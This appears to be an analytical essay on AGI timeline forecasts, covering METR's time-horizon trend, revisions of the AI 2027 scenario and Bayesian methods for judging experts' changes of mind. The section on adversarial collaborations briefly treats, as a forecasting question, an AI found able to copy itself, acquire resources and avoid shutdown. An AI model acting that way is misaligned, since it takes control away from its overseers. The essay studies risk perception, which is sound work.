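METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025, so nobody could have extrapolated it in 2020 or 2022. The models on the chart had been public, but no one had measured them in this way. The trend also sped up, with the doubling time falling from 210 days to 135. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about 11 doublings, which take 6.3 years at the slower rate and 4.1 at the faster one. Someone who had fully accepted the original trend would still have had to shorten their forecast by about two years in response to this new information.

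Some critics give the chart no weight. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, argues that METR's method contains so many compounding errors that people should not update on the chart at all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis say it is misguided to use the chart to predict what future AI will be able to do.

Not updating at all is hard to defend, because it requires the measured growth to be just as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. The time horizon at 80% success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to more than three hours in 2026. That is more than a thousandfold increase, which errors in timing individual tasks can't plausibly explain. But someone can accept that the models improved enormously and still doubt that they could do three-hour tasks in an office.

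Naam makes this objection with data from inside the companies. He estimates that, at 80% success, AI handles real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting a general capability score into METR's time horizon gives estimates of about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, 41 times the Google figure. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the particular area might work up to ten times faster.

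If the horizon doubled every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about 20 months, or five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts imply. If that continues, extrapolations from METR's chart will be wrong by much more than 20 months. But his evidence covers one company and only a few months, and OpenAI changed its method between its two data releases. Staff may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

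Revenue measures usefulness without relying on test problems, and even the optimistic group in Epoch AI's comparison underestimated it. But revenue and time horizons share a weakness as evidence about the distant future, because both trends must break at some point and past data don't show when. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, grew about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. Another six years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 24 times the present output of the world economy. The time-horizon trend, however, has to hold for only another ten or so doublings to matter for AGI.

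### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Several people who expected rapid progress in 2025 were wrong, so simply expecting everything sooner is not a reliable rule. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's forecast as mostly false; he had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, and it did not.

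The most thorough grading of a forecast of rapid AI progress is the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* compares each number in *AI 2027* with what happened and estimates the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. In early 2026 the overall figure was about 65%.

The individual measures varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

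The 65% also depends on how the group combined its predictions. It averaged the categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of the trajectory that the group had originally published on its graph, which contained an error.

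One low grade came from a revised estimate. The group later decided that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its old one for the beginning. Comparing the two showed almost no progress, even though AI may have helped researchers more as the year went on.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace. According to Kokotajlo, it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%. When a scenario covers only a few years, progress can be a third slower than predicted and still bring the main events within a year or two of the predicted date. The slow progress of 2025 is therefore evidence against the most aggressive dates,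 but it gives little support to a forecast of 2050.

Several forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025. Greenblatt became more sceptical of very fast progress in response to new information. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and had carried out several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. If these investments were going to produce a sudden leap, he should have seen it by August 2025, but he had not.

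### Two revisions taken apart

The AI Futures Project's revisions are among the few in which an outsider can separate the effects of new evidence from those of changed assumptions. The first came in December 2025, when the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later. The group attributed a significant part of the delay to a less optimistic assumption about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

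Forecasts depend heavily on how much AI is assumed to speed up research. For example, suppose full coding automation is six years away at the normal speed of research. If AI doubles the average speed along the way, automation takes three years. If AI raises the speed by only 20%, it takes five. A modeller who lowers the assumed speedup from a doubling to 20% therefore moves the date back two years without any new benchmark result.

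The group had some new evidence about the speed-up, including METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. But that trial covered only open-source programmers using the tools of early 2025. When Anthropic later surveyed its own technical staff, the median respondent reported a twofold speed-up in coding. The group had to decide how to extend this thin and conflicting evidence several years ahead.

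Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's, because he had never fully trusted the old model. Its forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was December 2028, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model.

The second revision, the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, combined new measurements with a judgment about what an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and he lowered the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

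A simple calculation shows roughly how much each change contributed. It starts from the 1.5-hour record of April 2026 and assumes steady doubling and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 months |
| Three-year horizon, doubling every 4 months | 12.0 | 48 months |
| One-year horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | 10.4 | 57 months |
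| One-year horizon, doubling every 4 months | 10.4 | 42 months |

Together the two changes bring the forecast forward by about 24 months. Faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18 of those months, or two-thirds to three-quarters of the revision, depending on which change is applied first. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine. These are not Kokotajlo's own calculations. His model allows for AI speeding up its own development, so it gives earlier dates and a smaller total change, but the shares are probably similar.

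The group changed methods again in August 2026. It now saw large weaknesses in using time horizons to date the Automated Coder, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. It gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to an Automated Coder. The date barely moved even though the method was largely new, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement between methods is a little weaker as evidence than it sounds, because he chose the inputs to all of them himself.

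### One surprise counted many times

Forecasts of different AI benchmarks tend to fail together. If a company finds a better training method, scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge may all rise in the same month. A long list of benchmarks on which experts underestimated AI is therefore weaker evidence that they are slow to update than it would be if the errors were independent.

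Suppose a careful forecaster gives medians for ten benchmarks, and each outcome has an even chance of being higher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten exceed her forecasts is one in 1,024. If they all depend only on whether AI has a fast year, the chance is one in two, and ten underestimates are no stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one.

Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because they read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal size and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as

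*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With 421 people and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five.

The revenue question in Epoch AI's comparison contained a shared error of this kind. The survey listed the companies' combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, but that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. Hundreds of people were given the same outdated starting point, which explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

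The underestimates described above also overlap. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU, so their results partly reflect the same surprise. LEAP's two misses were each due to a single model, GPT-5.2 for one and the Mythos preview for the other. That leaves perhaps three or four separate surprises between 2021 and 2026, mostly in the same direction except for the mixed results of 2025. This is moderate evidence that experts as a group reacted too slowly to progress in language models, but much weaker evidence about any one person.

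### Hindsight, and the dispute of November 2026

In 2026 it is easy to pick out the trends that continued, but forecasters in early 2025 could also see SWE-bench Verified scores climbing steeply. Some argued that benchmarks usually rise quickly to their ceiling from that point. A writer at Epoch AI thinks those arguments were sound and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. If it had reached 95%, someone would now cite it as a trend that sceptics had ignored.

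Whether a revision looks reasonable also depends on when it is judged. In early 2026, when *AI 2027* had a grade of 65%, Kokotajlo's decision to lengthen his timeline looked like a sensible response to slow progress. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. An assumption about this same speed-up had been a major reason for pushing their dates back in December 2025, and it now looked much too cautious. They suggested several explanations for their model's failure but could not settle on one. The December revision may still have been reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

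How surprising the November finding should have been depends on whether one uses METR's central estimate or its lower end. The central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, far above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller increase, its speed-up would be about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

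Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks people should have updated earlier, points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for its model Opus 5.5. He concedes that someone looking only at publicly released models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change in its rate. He thinks that adding Anthropic's unreleased models to the chart rules out that reading. METR's investigators also had access to evidence that outsiders still cannot see.

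A forecaster who read Anthropic's figure in September could reasonably have discounted it, since the company was assessing its own product, but she should still have revised her estimate partway toward it. If she had already gone from no speed-up to a speed-up of 1.5, METR's central estimate would have required only a small further revision. Forecasters who made a large revision in November had either missed Anthropic's figure or given it almost no weight, so at least part of their revision was late. Some of those large revisions may also have been too large, because the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

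## How can one tell gradual updating from sudden conversion in a given case?

Kokotajlo and Lifland date their forecasts and often give their reasons, so observers can examine their revisions in detail. Most changes of mind are less well documented, and it helps to ask the same questions about each one in the same order.

### A procedure in seven steps

As an invented example, an economist gives 2060 as her median date for AGI in March 2023, and 2035 in March 2025.

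1. Fix the milestone. Find out how she defined AGI each time, and whether each date was a median, a most likely year or the output of a model. If these differ, the two dates cannot be compared as they stand. The newspapers that overstated Kokotajlo's shift in January 2026 went wrong here.
2. Use the same person's forecasts, as she stated them at the time. An average for her profession won't do, and neither will her later memory of what she used to think.
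3. Convert the dates to a probability by a fixed year. With a constant hazard, her two medians imply a 27% chance of AGI by March 2040 and then a 65% chance. If she stated probabilities herself, use those.
4. Allow for the time that passed. Two years without AGI would have lowered the 27% to just under 25% even if she had learned nothing else.
5. Compute the Bayes factor that the change implies, which is the new odds divided by the old odds. A rise from 10% to 50% takes the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so it needs a factor of 9. The economist's rise from just under 25% to 65% needs about 5.6.
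6. List the evidence that became public between the two forecasts, and ask whether it was that many times likelier if AGI arrives by 2040 than if it doesn't. If the list seems to be worth a factor of 2, a factor of 2.8 is left over. It must come from older evidence, further thought or a mistake.
7. Look for anything she said beforehand about what would change her mind.

The result depends on which year is fixed. For the economist's two medians, the factor is about 4.2 for 2030 and 7.8 for 2050. An analyst should choose the year before doing the calculation, or report a range.

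Many small pieces of evidence can add up to a large change in an expert's view. If each month for two years brings independent evidence that is 1.1 times likelier under one view than the other, the combined evidence favors that view by a factor of roughly 10. The size of a change therefore doesn't show how quickly it happened, which has to be determined from the dates of the forecasts.

### Drift or step?

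Change-point analysis is a family of statistical methods for detecting whether and when a series changed its behaviour. A simple version fits two models to a person's forecasts. In the steady-drift model, the forecast moves by the same amount every month. In the single-step model, it changes once, from one constant level to another. The analyst tries every possible date for the step, keeps the one that fits the forecasts best, and then compares the two models' errors.

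The comparison works best on log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the expert's probability. Each piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its Bayes factor to the log odds, so evidence of equal strength every month produces a straight line when the log odds are plotted over time. Median dates are unsuitable because they can jump when the expert's beliefs hardly change.

Here are two invented forecasters who state their probability of AGI by 2040 every month.

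| Month | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 10% |
| February | 13% | 14% |
| March | 12% | 12% |
| April | 17% | 15% |
| May | 20% | 11% |
| June | 19% | 13% |
| July | 17% | 17% |
| August | 28% | 15% |
| September | 35% | 48% |
| October | 33% | 52% |
| November | 44% | 46% |
| December | 43% | 51% |
| January | 50% | 50% |

If an interviewer questions two forecasters only in January and the following January, and each answers 10% and then 50%, the data cannot favour gradual or sudden change, because a straight line and a step both fit two points exactly. Adding July makes the answers 10%, 17% and 50% for both people. Measured in log-odds, the squared errors total 0.16 for the best line and 0.19 for the best step. That difference is too small to matter, and three answers give the analyst almost no way to judge how much a forecaster's numbers vary at random. Even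 a July answer of 10% would have shown only that the change came in the second half of the year, whether in one jump or over six months of drift.

The full series distinguishes the two. For A, the squared error is 0.35 for the line and 1.17 for the best step. For B, it is 2.41 for the line and 0.33 for a step between August and September. The step model has an advantage because the analyst can choose its date, so it should fit much better than the line before anyone prefers it, as it does for B.

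Monthly answers also show the size of each revision. B's September revision implies a Bayes factor of about 5, while none of her other revisions implies more than 1.5 in either direction. A's largest revision implies a factor of 1.9. An analyst looking for the cause of B's change can focus on what she learned in a single month.

Simple change-point methods assume the misses are independent from one month to the next. Real forecasts probably break this assumption, because each one starts from the last. A series that wanders at random can easily seem to contain a trend or a step. Comparing the monthly revisions, as above, is a partial safeguard. Augenblick and Rabin's movement test doesn't help here, because a year of answers contains far too little movement.

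Even a clear step doesn't show what caused it. B may have responded correctly to strong news in September, or she may have read three years of old papers on holiday.

### Stating the update in advance

The strongest design is to ask experts, before anyone knows whether an event will happen, how it would change their forecasts. A hypothetical forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20%. She sees a 30% chance that AI will complete month-long software projects by the end of next year, and says she would raise her forecast to 38% if it did. She must then expect to lower it to about 12% if it doesn't, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%.

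At the end of next year, an observer can compare her new forecast with her plan. If AI completes the projects and she moves to 40%, she has made almost exactly the jump she announced. If she moves to 70%, the projects explain the rise to 38%, and something else must account for the remaining Bayes factor of nearly 4.

Such questions can also detect a change in how a person thinks. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum essay, describes comparing people's models of the world by asking them many conditional questions about the same outcome and seeing which events most affect each person's forecast. An interviewer could ask one expert the same questions before and after a large revision. If the same events still affect her forecast most, she has only changed her estimate. If different events do, she has probably begun to reason from a different model, as a convert does.

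The Forecasting Research Institute has tried the method on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 researchers concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants held one-to-one calls every two weeks, in which each person tried to summarise the other's view.

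A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. These changes imply Bayes factors of only about 1.2 and 0.75. By the end, both groups could state the other's best arguments well, so lack of understanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

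Without the participants' written reasons, an observer could easily misread even these small changes as the effect of eight weeks with sceptics. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, a Bayes factor of 3.5 against catastrophe, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely.

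Asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds works less well. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

### The questions that divided the camps

The 22 participants and the organisers proposed about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and change people's estimates, and the participants made forecasts on the best of them. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how much the answer should change a person's forecast on average, weighted by how likely each answer is.

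The question that would bring the camps closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For one typical pair, whose forecasts of catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by 1.2 points on average.

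The concerned member of that pair, whom the researchers call Yael, began at 22.9%. She planned to raise her forecast to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. If METR has found nothing by the deadline and Yael's forecast is then 5%, that result will explain only a small part of the drop.

The sceptics' median would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities. Some concerned participants would worry more, because the finding would suggest that powerful AI was closer, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem by then. An outsider who lists the evidence in step six could therefore be wrong even about which way it should move a particular expert.

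Other questions would drive the camps further apart. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic wouldn't move. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each camp would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that trusted peers would have found new information, rather than that participants defer to them, but the study could not separate the two.

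The collaboration concerned risk more than dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the camps differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants. A study designed around AGI dates might find that quite different questions divide the camps.

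In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked which events would substantially change each person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimates of that risk.

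Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems would cause large-scale loss of access to things like money, voting or the internet. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts also valued those, but put more weight on whether researchers had aligned AI with human intentions.

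McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, and that all the experts were highly concerned and all the superforecasters fairly sceptical. The study therefore can't show whether profession or prior opinion determines which evidence matters to someone. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with conditional forecasts of extinction.

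Neither study has yet tested whether people update as they said they would, because most of the events have deadlines in 2030 or later. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as the questions resolve. People may find reasons not to update as planned. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, for example, objected in advance that METR might find the dangerous abilities in a form so weak that the answer would be "Yes, but only barely".

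### Kokotajlo in 2020

The first step of the procedure excludes the best-known number in Kokotajlo's record, his November 2020 forecast, because it concerned a point of no return rather than AGI. The next usable entry in the AI Futures Project's log is his August 2021 median of 2029. It only just passes the second step because he reported it later from memory.

In early 2020 he had given human-level AI a 40% chance by 2040. About 18 months without it would lower that to 38%. Under a constant hazard, the later median implies about 80% by 2040, so the change needs a Bayes factor between six and seven. (With mid-2029 as the fixed year, it needs about 4.5, a little more than the earlier estimate, which made no allowance for those 18 months.)

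According to the log, he moved a long way in about 18 months, more than a year before ChatGPT. He had followed the field since about 2013, so he was less likely to be catching up after years of inattention. GPT-3 came out during those 18 months, which gave him important news to respond to. His new view lasted, since he later wrote that after he joined OpenAI, AI had developed mostly as he expected.

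But the log has no AGI forecast between the two dates and no reason for the change, so it is consistent with either a single jump in the summer of 2020 or a steady revision by a factor of about 1.1 every month. To judge whether GPT-3 justified such a large change, one would also need to know what he had expected from a model of that size. That isn't in the log, though it might be in his records from 2020.

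### Hinton in 2023

The second step is hard to apply to Hinton because the available account of his old view comes from interviews he gave after changing it. The third is no easier, since he gave ranges without saying how probable they were.

The Bayes factor depends heavily on which of his statements are used and how his ranges are read. If the 20 to 50 years he recalled in March 2023 covered the middle half of his old distribution, he had given general-purpose AI a 25% chance within 20 years. If his new "20 or less" meant about 50%, the Bayes factor is 3. But if the ranges he gave in May, 30 to 50 years or more and then 5 to 20, each covered the middle 80%, the chance he gave such AI within 20 years rose from less than 10% to about 90%, which needs a factor of more than 81. A factor that could be anywhere between 3 and 81 is too uncertain to compare usefully with any list of evidence.

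His reasons for changing his mind are more informative than the dates. How much the latest language models knew was partly new in 2023. But identical copies of a neural network could learn separately and share the results long before then, and few people understood neural networks better than he did. So he seems to have changed his mind partly because of recent news and partly because he was late to recognize an older fact.

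The interviews do show that he had begun to reason from a different model, in which digital networks might learn better than brains. This fits the second half of the definition of a sudden conversion. The only evidence for the first half is his statement that he had held the old view until quite recently. A dated forecast from 2021 or 2022 would help a great deal, as would any earlier remark about what a language model would have to do to impress him.

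### The forecasters of early 2026

The revisions between January and April 2026 are much better documented, at least for Kokotajlo and Lifland. They used the same definition of an Automated Coder both times, dated their forecasts and gave their reasons at the time of the change. Three months is also too short for the passage of time itself to matter much.

Assuming a constant hazard rate, their new medians imply that Kokotajlo's probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 rose from about 39% to 57%, and Lifland's from about 27% to 36%. These changes correspond to Bayes factors of about 2.1 and 1.5. New measurements showing faster growth in AI's time horizon could plausibly be evidence of that strength, although Kokotajlo's revision was partly due to his lowering the level of ability he thought an Automated Coder would need.

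These changes do not look like conversions, because they were modest, both men kept reasoning in much the same way, and both had lengthened their timelines only months before. That reversal also makes it less likely that they were slowly recognizing a single old trend. They published no forecasts between January and April, so it is less clear whether they moved steadily over that period or mostly when METR published particular results.

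The record is weaker for the other people who shortened their timelines in those months, since their definitions varied and many of their ranges are guesses. Cotra is an exception because readers could compare METR's result for a new model with the range she had published in January. If others had also said in January what they would conclude from a 12-hour time horizon in February, readers could check whether they were responding to METR or to one another.

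### What each kind of change leaves behind

A case may show signs from several columns of this table, as Hinton's does. A sudden conversion can begin as a jump on news or as delayed recognition. The best sign of a conversion is that the person treats different questions as important afterwards.

| Trace | Gradual updating | Rational jump on news | Delayed recognition | Merely apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
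| Monthly probability for a fixed year | Many small revisions | One large revision soon after the news | One late jump, or a long run of revisions in the same direction | Little or no change |
| Date of the main evidence | Spread across the whole period | Just before the revision | Well before the revision | No new evidence needed |
| Implied Bayes factor | In line with each month's evidence | In line with one strong piece of evidence | Larger than the new evidence can support | Close to 1 after correcting for definition, summary and calendar |
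| Earlier statements about what would change the person's mind | Small updates planned for ordinary results | An update of about this size planned for this event | Conditions met earlier, with no revision at the time | Still hold |
| Attentive forecasters who began with similar views | Move at a similar pace | Move at about the same time | Moved earlier | Have no reason to move |
| Reasons given at the time | Several recent results | One recent event | An old trend, or an argument the person already knew | A different milestone, statistic or question format |
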